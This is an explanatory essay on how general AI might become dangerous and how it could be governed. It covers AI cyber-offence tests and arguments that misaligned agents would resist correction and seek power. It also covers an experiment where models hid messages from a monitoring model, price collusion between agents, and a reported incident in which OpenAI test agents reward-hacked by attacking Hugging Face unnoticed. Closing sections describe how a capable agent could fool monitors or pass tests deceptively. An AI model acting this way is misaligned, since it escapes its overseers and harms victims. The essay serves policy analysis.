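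GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The first model to complete a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network, did so only in April. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in three of its ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Astra's result by urging organisations to reassess their defences.

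The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, as Thesis9 notes, a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Tests on real software and hardware also show limits to the skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

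Even so, these results fit Transformer's prediction quite well. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-protected network in an afternoon, but it didn't meet the standard for an employee on any of Epoch's office tasks. If someone removed its safeguards, it could still be used to attack a company, despite its weakness at planning research projects.

But GPT-6.2 Astra isn't a narrow system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently. The results therefore support the claim that one skill can be enough to make a system dangerous, but they suggest that the most dangerous savants will be general models rather than the specialised software Sotos expects.

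### The other steps

Sceptics object that a catastrophe takes many skills. Sotos recounts a scenario from Bostrom in which a superintelligence tries to destroy humanity with a plague. It has to design a microbe, recruit or deceive human accomplices, obtain supplies and get somebody to make the organism, all without being caught. A system with uneven skills might design the microbe brilliantly and fail at the rest. If it had a 99% chance of success at one step and a 30% chance at each of four others, the plan would work less than 1% of the time. Each failure could also alert people, who would make the next attempt harder.

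This is a good objection to the idea that an uneven machine would destroy the world by itself. It is much less reassuring about people who use machines, because they can do some of the steps themselves. Suppose a well-organised group can't do the first step at all but has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the other four. If a machine does the first step, the group's chance of success rises from zero to about 41%. The remaining protection is that few groups both want to cause such a disaster and are competent at everything else it requires.

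A long series of steps of the same kind also gives less protection than it seems to, because a small gain in reliability at each step can turn an occasional success into a routine one. The easier cyber range had 32 steps. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of completing each one, it would finish the whole attack about 30% of the time, which was Claude Mythos Preview's success rate. With a 99.5% chance at each step, it would finish 85% of the time.

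Steps that require different abilities are harder to cover this way, because a model that gets better at programming may still be bad at running a laboratory. But models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the objection is strongest for today's systems and weakens as their worst abilities improve.

### One capable agent with the wrong goals

The best-known warnings are about an AI agent that could cause harm without a malicious user. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts with training, which can produce a model that gives good answers without anyone understanding how, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*.

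Developers can reward good behaviour during training, but they can't write a goal into the model and check that it is there. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a sufficiently intelligent AI will have lasting goals that are only loosely related to what its developers trained it to do. An agent can better achieve almost any goal if it controls more resources and nobody switches it off or changes it. The AI therefore has a reason to resist correction and gain power, even if it has no ill will. If it is far more capable than people, they won't be able to stop it.

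The AI in this argument needs to do much more than the AI in the argument about a single skill. It has to make long plans, hide them, and respond to opponents. It doesn't have to resemble a person, though, so Schneider's criticism of strict AGI doesn't affect the argument. The uneven abilities of today's AI systems don't refute it either, because Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about a superintelligence, which by definition lacks most of their weaknesses.

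A review in the legal and security publication Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The existence of many AIs matters most for the last question. A single rogue agent would have a much harder time defeating humanity if a thousand equally capable systems were already helping people.

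Yudkowsky and Soares don't think multiple AIs would keep one another in check. In their view, superintelligent AIs with different goals could agree to divide the world's resources instead of fighting over them, and could leave people out of the deal because people would have little to offer and couldn't verify the terms. Competition would protect people only if some of the AIs were on their side, and perhaps none would be if developers trained them all by the same unreliable methods.

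Whether this answer works depends on how well AIs can bargain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives some reasons to think they could bargain better than people. Since an AI is made of code, one agent might be able to inspect another and confirm that it will keep a promise. Copies of one model might also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. But negotiations often fail because each side hides information to get a better deal, and Hammond and colleagues warn that smarter agents won't necessarily solve this problem, since it comes from their incentives. So the AIs might not reach the agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, although a war between superintelligences could be just as bad for people as that agreement.

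There is also some evidence that AIs can sometimes deceive an AI that is watching them. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), one language model had to send another a hidden message in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-2 couldn't do it. GPT-3.5 succeeded without detection 18% of the time and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, though nobody had trained them for it. The researchers had told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would choose to. But it is a reason not to assume that an AI overseer will become more effective simply because it is as capable as the AIs it oversees.

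### How well-behaved agents can combine badly

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Most of the problems they describe don't involve a rogue agent.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. Both were supposed to clear a path. Each would have acted correctly among drivers who followed the rules it had learned, but when the two shared a road, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

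In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a needlessly bad result, meaning that another possible result would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. For example, five fishing boats might share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, where the fish left after each month's catch double before the next. If each boat takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, only 40 tonnes remain after the first month. These grow to 80, the boats take 60, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third month the boats empty the lake.

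Testing a single boat would miss the problem, because one boat that took 12 tonnes would leave 88, and the lake would be full again a month later. Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave 15 language models problems like this one, involving fish, pasture and pollution. Even the best models kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. It usually harms customers, who pay more when firms stop undercutting one another.

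Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, since more capable agents can communicate with and predict one another better. But they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. An agent that is better at serving its owner may also be better at taking fish before its neighbours do. Making every agent do what its owner wants doesn't solve this, because the owners want different things.

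Tests can detect such failures. The researchers found all of them by testing agents together, and it is easy to put two driving models on one simulated road. The difficulty is the number of combinations. A hundred different agents can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and on the open internet nobody has a complete list of the agents. Hammond and colleagues say that developers currently test their systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon interact.

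### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Simple programs can produce absurd results by reacting to each other. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 99% of its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charges 125%, perhaps because its owner has better reviews. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 every round, so a $40 book would reach $24 million after 63 rounds.

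Prices that are a little too high because programs have learned not to compete are much harder to notice than a $24 million textbook. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices that stay above the competitive level even though nobody designed the programs to collude.

To see why this can happen, imagine two shops that sell the same product. If both charge a high price, each earns $50 a week. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 that week. If both charge a low price, each earns $20. A shop that thinks only about this week will undercut its rival. But if the rival responds with a price war, the shop gains $30 once and then loses $30 for every week the war lasts. In general, undercutting doesn't pay if

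one-week gain < weekly loss × number of weeks of war

A two-week price war is enough to make undercutting a mistake, if we ignore any preference for having money sooner. Both shops can then keep their prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

Economists knew this about human managers long before AI. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can discover it by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps an estimate, called Q, of how much profit it will eventually earn by charging a particular price in a particular situation. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

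new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, δ sets how much it values future profit, and "best next Q" is its highest estimate for the situation it is now in. If undercutting leads to a price war, the best next Q is low, and the estimate for undercutting falls even though the immediate profit was high. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) explain in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the programs ended up charging high prices and punishing price cuts over several rounds, more mildly each time.

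Testing one program against a rival with a fixed price would not reveal this. Such a rival never retaliates, so undercutting it earns $80 every week instead of $50, and a program that learned under these conditions would look perfectly competitive. The high prices appear only when each program faces another that reacts to it.

Many people doubted that this mattered outside the laboratory, because Q-learning programs need long and expensive training and a clever competitor can exploit them. Fish and colleagues removed much of this doubt by running the experiment with language models, which don't need special training. They told each agent in ordinary words to maximise long-term profit. Each agent could see the others' prices and how much it had sold, but the agents couldn't send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer. The agents still settled quickly on prices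 well above the competitive level.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but under the first version the firms earned nearly as much as if one monopolist had owned them both. Fish and colleagues found that agents given the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning contributed to the higher prices, they returned to an earlier point in the experiment and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

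They got similar results when the competing firms used different algorithms or faced different demand, and with the newer model GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell, instead of setting prices, divided the market between them, also without being told to.

There is evidence from real markets too. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using programs that adjust prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins then rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. For a station that had been making 8 cents a litre, that margin increase would have added about 2 cents to the price. The rise fits what happened in the experiments, though the programs might also have raised margins by predicting demand better, and real stations are much harder to study than simulated ones.

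This is a clear case of harm from interaction between agents that were not superintelligent and did what their owners asked. But part of the cause was inside each agent, since changing a few lines of its instructions or reasoning changed the price. A developer who knew what to look for could therefore reduce the problem by studying individual agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted together in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't learn what its agents had done until about a week later. The incident is the best evidence so far that a group of AI agents can cause a serious problem that its owner didn't intend and didn't notice at the time.

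Supporters of the linked-systems view can point out that the agents shared what they learned, and that more of them joined as the attack went on. Someone looking at a single agent's work would have seen only a small part of the attack. This is close to what Schneider and Kilian meant by the megasystem control problem.

But the agents ran on two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, and the prototype led the effort. Both models were OpenAI's, and the agents were working in its test environment. So the danger didn't come from narrow systems combining into a general one, or from rival companies' products interacting on the internet. A supporter of the direct view can say that general ability came before the group, as that view predicts.

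The argument about wrong goals also fits this case. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward in a way its developers didn't intend. The agents were trying to get credit for extremely difficult problems, some of which may have been impossible. This motive came from how OpenAI had trained and tested the models, so a single agent could have had it too. The attack also depended on one dangerous skill, hacking, as Transformer would expect.

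The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that the group was much more capable than its members, even though GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the AI Security Institute's range when it worked alone. Hugging Face was a different target, and the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had help from a stronger model. To find out how much the group added, researchers would have to repeat the test safely with the same number of agents and the same amount of computing, but prevent the agents from communicating. If the separate agents got just as far, the number of attempts would explain the attack better than cooperation would.

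### More intelligent or harder to oversee?

A group is more intelligent than its members if it can achieve a wide range of goals that no member could achieve alone, even with the same tools and enough time. By this standard, several of the group failures are evidence of less intelligence. The two driving models did worse together than either would have done in its own country, and the language models ruined a shared pasture that one sensible owner could easily have managed.

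The pricing agents earned their owners more than competition would have. But one equally capable agent setting prices for both shops could have done at least as well, because two firms that collude can't earn more in total than a monopolist who controls both prices. The pair gained by avoiding competition that benefits customers, not through any new ability, and it left regulators with no agreement or secret message to find.

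Hammond and colleagues list "emergent agency" among the causes of risk: the possibility that harmless systems could combine into something with new abilities or goals. Drexler had a similar concern about connected services. The closest thing to evidence for new abilities is the success of some teams of copies of the same system, but those teams mostly made better use of skills that each copy already had.

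The evidence that groups are harder to oversee is much stronger. OpenAI controlled all the agents in the Hugging Face incident and still took days to discover what they had done. In the 2010 stock market crash, no single firm had programmed the fall. A regulator examining each petrol station's software separately might find nothing illegal. In each case, an overseer would have had to watch how the systems affected one another as well as what each one did.

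This supports part of Schneider's claim about danger, but it doesn't show that linked systems are the main danger. The harms that researchers have observed from interaction, such as higher prices and a brief market crash, are far smaller than the catastrophes that Sotos or Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But those catastrophes haven't happened, and the case for them rests mostly on argument. Hammond and colleagues don't rank the risks. They left out the problem of giving an AI the right goals because it would exist even if there were only one AI.

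The dangers of interaction do not depend on how general AI first arises. Even if one laboratory built a general AI directly, millions of copies could soon be setting prices, competing for resources and working for people who disagree with one another.

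## What each view asks of testing and regulation

The European Union's AI Act and the leading companies' own safety policies mostly apply to individual models and the companies that train them. This focus suits the direct view, which expects the first AGI to be one system. Supporters of the linked-systems view want extra rules for groups of agents, but they disagree about how well anyone could enforce them.

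### One model at a time

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The legal definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 51 Classification of general-purpose AI models* says that a general-purpose model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It falls into the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the law compares models with each other rather than with people, a regulator can apply the rule without deciding whether anything is an AGI. The rules also cover models that companies already sell, whereas Evans and colleagues feared that governments would legislate against hypothetical technology.

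Comparing every new model with the best ones would be slow, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Regulators can also put a model in the stricter class based on other criteria. Those that Mishcon de Reya lists include how independently the model works, what tools it can use and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

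The threshold is outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that the code would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it in the coming months and that the European Commission, which enforces these rules, hadn't committed to changing it. The law still had the original figure on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

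Supporters of the linked-systems view have a different reason to object to the threshold. If twenty companies each trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and then connected the models, the training would total 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, but no single model would reach it. Running a million copies of one model wouldn't bring it closer to the threshold either, because the threshold applies only to computing used in training.

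### Thresholds for dangerous skills

Companies can meet their duties under the Act by following the voluntary code. Each company writes a framework that divides a risk into tiers and describes the safeguards it will add when a model reaches each tier. It also estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Every company that signs has to consider four risks: weapons such as biological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model.

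Dragan and colleagues describe a similar approach already in use at Google DeepMind, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and looks for the thresholds at which a model needs tighter security. They list accidents and "structural risks" among the dangers of AGI but concentrate on people misusing a system and on a system pursuing the wrong goals.

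Transformer's argument about dangerous skills implies a need for thresholds for particular skills, which don't require a definition of AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra is far better at breaking into networks than at office work, so people can argue about whether it is an AGI, but a company with a threshold for cyberattacks has to act either way.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models wouldn't cover some of the software that worries Sotos, though. A program that only designed viruses would lack the required "significant generality", however dangerous it was.

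### Where the model rules reach groups

The code applies to models "and not AI systems", but it lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI among the possible sources of risk. It also tells companies to consider the software that people may build around a model. A company that follows the code carefully should therefore test how its model behaves among other agents.

The harder problem is deciding who is responsible when systems from different companies interact. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four kinds of responsibility that a company must assign: oversight of risk, ownership of risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four belong to people inside one company. If agents from OpenAI and Google together caused damage that neither company's agents would have caused alone, there could be nobody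 responsible for the interaction even if both companies had filled every role.

The Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and border control, come closer to regulating a network. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines from May 2026 treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. They treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose the same way. An employer couldn't escape the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third choose whom to interview.

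But this classification depends on what a system is intended to do. It would be hard to apply to the unplanned networks that worry Tomašev and colleagues most, because such networks have no intended purpose. The duties for high-risk systems also haven't started, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as those with safety components. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

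The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require safeguards or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

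By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that an advisory body for the Act discussed AI agents as a possible subject for future work. It also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself what companies claim about computing and test results.

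### How to tell that a network has become general

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes checking whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that none of them could solve alone. If those tasks covered a wide enough range of mental abilities, the network would show signs of being a patchwork AGI. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that the best groups could do and how often new collaborations produced new abilities.

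To compare a group of agents fairly with the best single agent, a tester would have to give the single agent the same tools and plenty of time. The tester would also need access to agents from every firm in the group, which is difficult if nobody knows who belongs to it.

The other sign is a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, and about 1% of the possible pairs (5,000 of 499,500) are in regular contact. Within one group of twelve agents, 91% of the pairs (60 of 66) are in regular contact. If this lasts for months while other partnerships form and dissolve, the twelve may have become what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

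A dense cluster of agents is a good reason to test what the group can do, but it isn't evidence of general intelligence, because the agents might just be running a company's payroll. Clusters can also be hard to track. An owner may delete an agent, copy it or replace it with another, so a group of twelve could continue after all its original members had gone.

### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't propose to monitor agents wherever they happen to meet. They want agents to trade in controlled markets, separated from the open internet, where every connection to the outside passes through a checkpoint. They divide the safeguards into four layers:

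- The design of the market sets the rules for trading and makes harmful behaviour expensive.
- Minimum standards keep out agents that are easy to manipulate or that an authorised person can't stop.
- Monitoring looks for new dangers while the market is running, with independent people who can intervene.
- Regulation from outside settles who is liable, what insurance agents need and how much power one group may acquire.

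Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one harmful action in five, and the failures are independent, one in 625 gets past all four. If all four miss the same actions, one in five still gets through. Shared failures are a real concern here because the monitors rely on records that the market itself produces. An agent that could falsify those records might escape the monitors and leave a court with no evidence.

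One of the measures is a circuit breaker, which slows or stops trading when something changes too fast. It might start by limiting how often a few agents can act, and in an emergency it could pause everything that isn't essential. People would then investigate before trading resumed. The stock market already had an automatic halt like this in the 2010 crash. A breaker would also have helped with the two pricing programs that drove up the price of a textbook on Amazon. In the earlier example, the rules raised a $40 price by about 24% a round, so a breaker set to stop them once the price had doubled would have done so after four rounds, at about $94.

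But a circuit breaker reacts to sudden changes, so two petrol stations whose pricing programs have learned not to undercut each other may keep their prices a little too high for years without triggering it.

Another measure makes an agent deposit a bond before it takes on a task that could do serious harm. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the victim or into an insurance fund. The agent also needs a digital identity that is tied to its legal owner, so the owner has a reason to care. If the owner keeps the gains from cheating either way, cheating doesn't pay when

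chance of being caught × bond > gain from cheating

For a gain of $10,000 and a 25% chance of being caught, the bond has to be more than $40,000. If the chance is only 1%, as it might be for well-hidden collusion, the bond has to exceed $1 million. Few small firms could afford that, so the market might end up with a handful of large owners, which the fourth layer is supposed to prevent.

Bonds also work only when somebody is at fault. The driving models that blocked an emergency vehicle had each followed the rules of a real country, so it would be hard to call either negligent. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents as the law treats a company, which is liable as a whole for what its employees do. This could work for a team that one firm set up, but a company exists in law because somebody registered it, and a network that formed by accident has no such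 registration.

### Tracing influence between models

Schneider's proposals are much less detailed. She told Markowitz that researchers need to do "circuit tracing at the network level". Circuit tracing, which Anthropic has worked on, is a way of looking inside a language model to see how it represents concepts. Schneider wants to study how one model changes what happens in another.

A researcher could, for example, alter one fact that agent A receives, see how its message to agent B changes, and then look for the effect inside B. Fish and colleagues did something similar within a single pricing agent. When they replaced its reasoning, it charged more. Doing this across a network requires access to the inside of competing companies' models, which the companies have little reason to allow. The Commission's power to request access to a model might help. If it requested access from two companies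 at once, its experts could test their models together.

Schneider also mentions models that train one another. If text written by model A ends up in model B's training data, A can influence B months later without sending it a message. Records of trades between agents wouldn't show this influence, so her proposal covers something the market rules don't.

She also wants international dialogue. She thinks pressure from other countries can sometimes improve the behaviour of governments such as China's, because they dislike being embarrassed. But she says both China and the United States have been sloppy with new technologies. Tomašev and colleagues want common standards across countries, so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents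 such as the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

Embarrassment works only if other people can see what a government is doing, so it would do little about the secret state networks that Schneider thinks may already exist. When Markowitz asked her whether the world has what it needs to build guardrails, she said she wasn't sure. She wanted independent scholars and journalists to examine these systems as well, because a company's ethicist is obligated first to the company.

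### Are networks easier or harder to govern?

Schneider thinks a network is harder to monitor than a single AI because "you can't point to one culprit". Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern. Nobody can fully read the reasoning inside a large model, but agents that work together have to send messages and make payments, which overseers can record and regulate.

Schneider and Tomašev and colleagues describe different networks, so both views could be right about their own. Schneider has in mind the open internet, where competing companies own the parts, some members may be hidden and nobody is in charge. She doesn't assume that outsiders can read the messages, and she warns that AI systems can develop a secret language. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the agents have many owners, but in their network somebody runs the market, knows who owns each agent and keeps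 a record that nobody can alter.

So a lot depends on whether agents will do their business in supervised markets. They may avoid them because safety checks cost money and slow agents down, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that careful agents could lose customers to careless ones. They hope that customers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate. They also admit that a market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but that each connection to the outside is a way for something dangerous to get out. A government could require agents to use supervised markets for certain work, such as moving large sums of money, but requiring this for every conversation between two agents would be much harder.

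Even in a supervised market, supervisors could record agents' messages without understanding them. Agents may hide messages in harmless-looking text, as GPT-4 sometimes managed to do, and the pricing agents didn't need messages at all. Even a complete record of what they did might look like ordinary business.

The volume of actions is also a problem. If agents in a market take a million actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, checking them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. In practice, AI monitors would have to choose which actions people see, so people would depend on models they can't fully understand to monitor other models like them. Clear ownership doesn't remove this problem. OpenAI was slow to discover the attack on Hugging Face even though it ran all the agents itself.

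Tomašev and colleagues are right that a network gives overseers more places to look than a single model does. But a network doesn't make the models inside it easier to understand, and the argument is convincing only for networks built to be supervised. For the open internet, Schneider's pessimism seems better founded.

### If one member is far ahead

Supporters of the direct view can reply that these market rules depend on a rough balance of ability. Suppose one agent is far more capable than the rest. A $1 million bond would do little to deter it if it can earn billions. It may be able to fool the weaker AI that judges its conduct, stay just below the limits that trigger a circuit breaker, or persuade the people who must approve its actions. Other agents can't discipline it by refusing to trade if it no longer needs them.

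Tomašev and colleagues concede much of this. They worry that a group of agents could outcompete everyone else, use its resources to resist correction, and take over the central systems that enforce the rules. They propose limiting how much computing and power any agent or group can acquire, and automatically isolating agents whose abilities jump. This could work if overseers have time to notice the jump and respond, but they may not if Byrnes is right that a single system could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly.

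Market rules also start too late for some dangers. They apply when an agent enters the market, but a laboratory may have a far more capable model that has not yet dealt with any outside agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's test environment. Under the EU's code, by contrast, companies should assess a model's risks during development as well as after release.

This is a strong argument against relying on market rules alone, but Tomašev and colleagues don't suggest doing so, since their second layer requires each agent to be safe before it joins. Tests of single models have a similar weakness, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The code calls for testers to guard against this, but they might not succeed.

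The reply also doesn't help with agents of roughly equal ability, which have caused most of the group failures researchers have observed. For example, two shops' agents can keep prices high even if neither is far more capable than the other.
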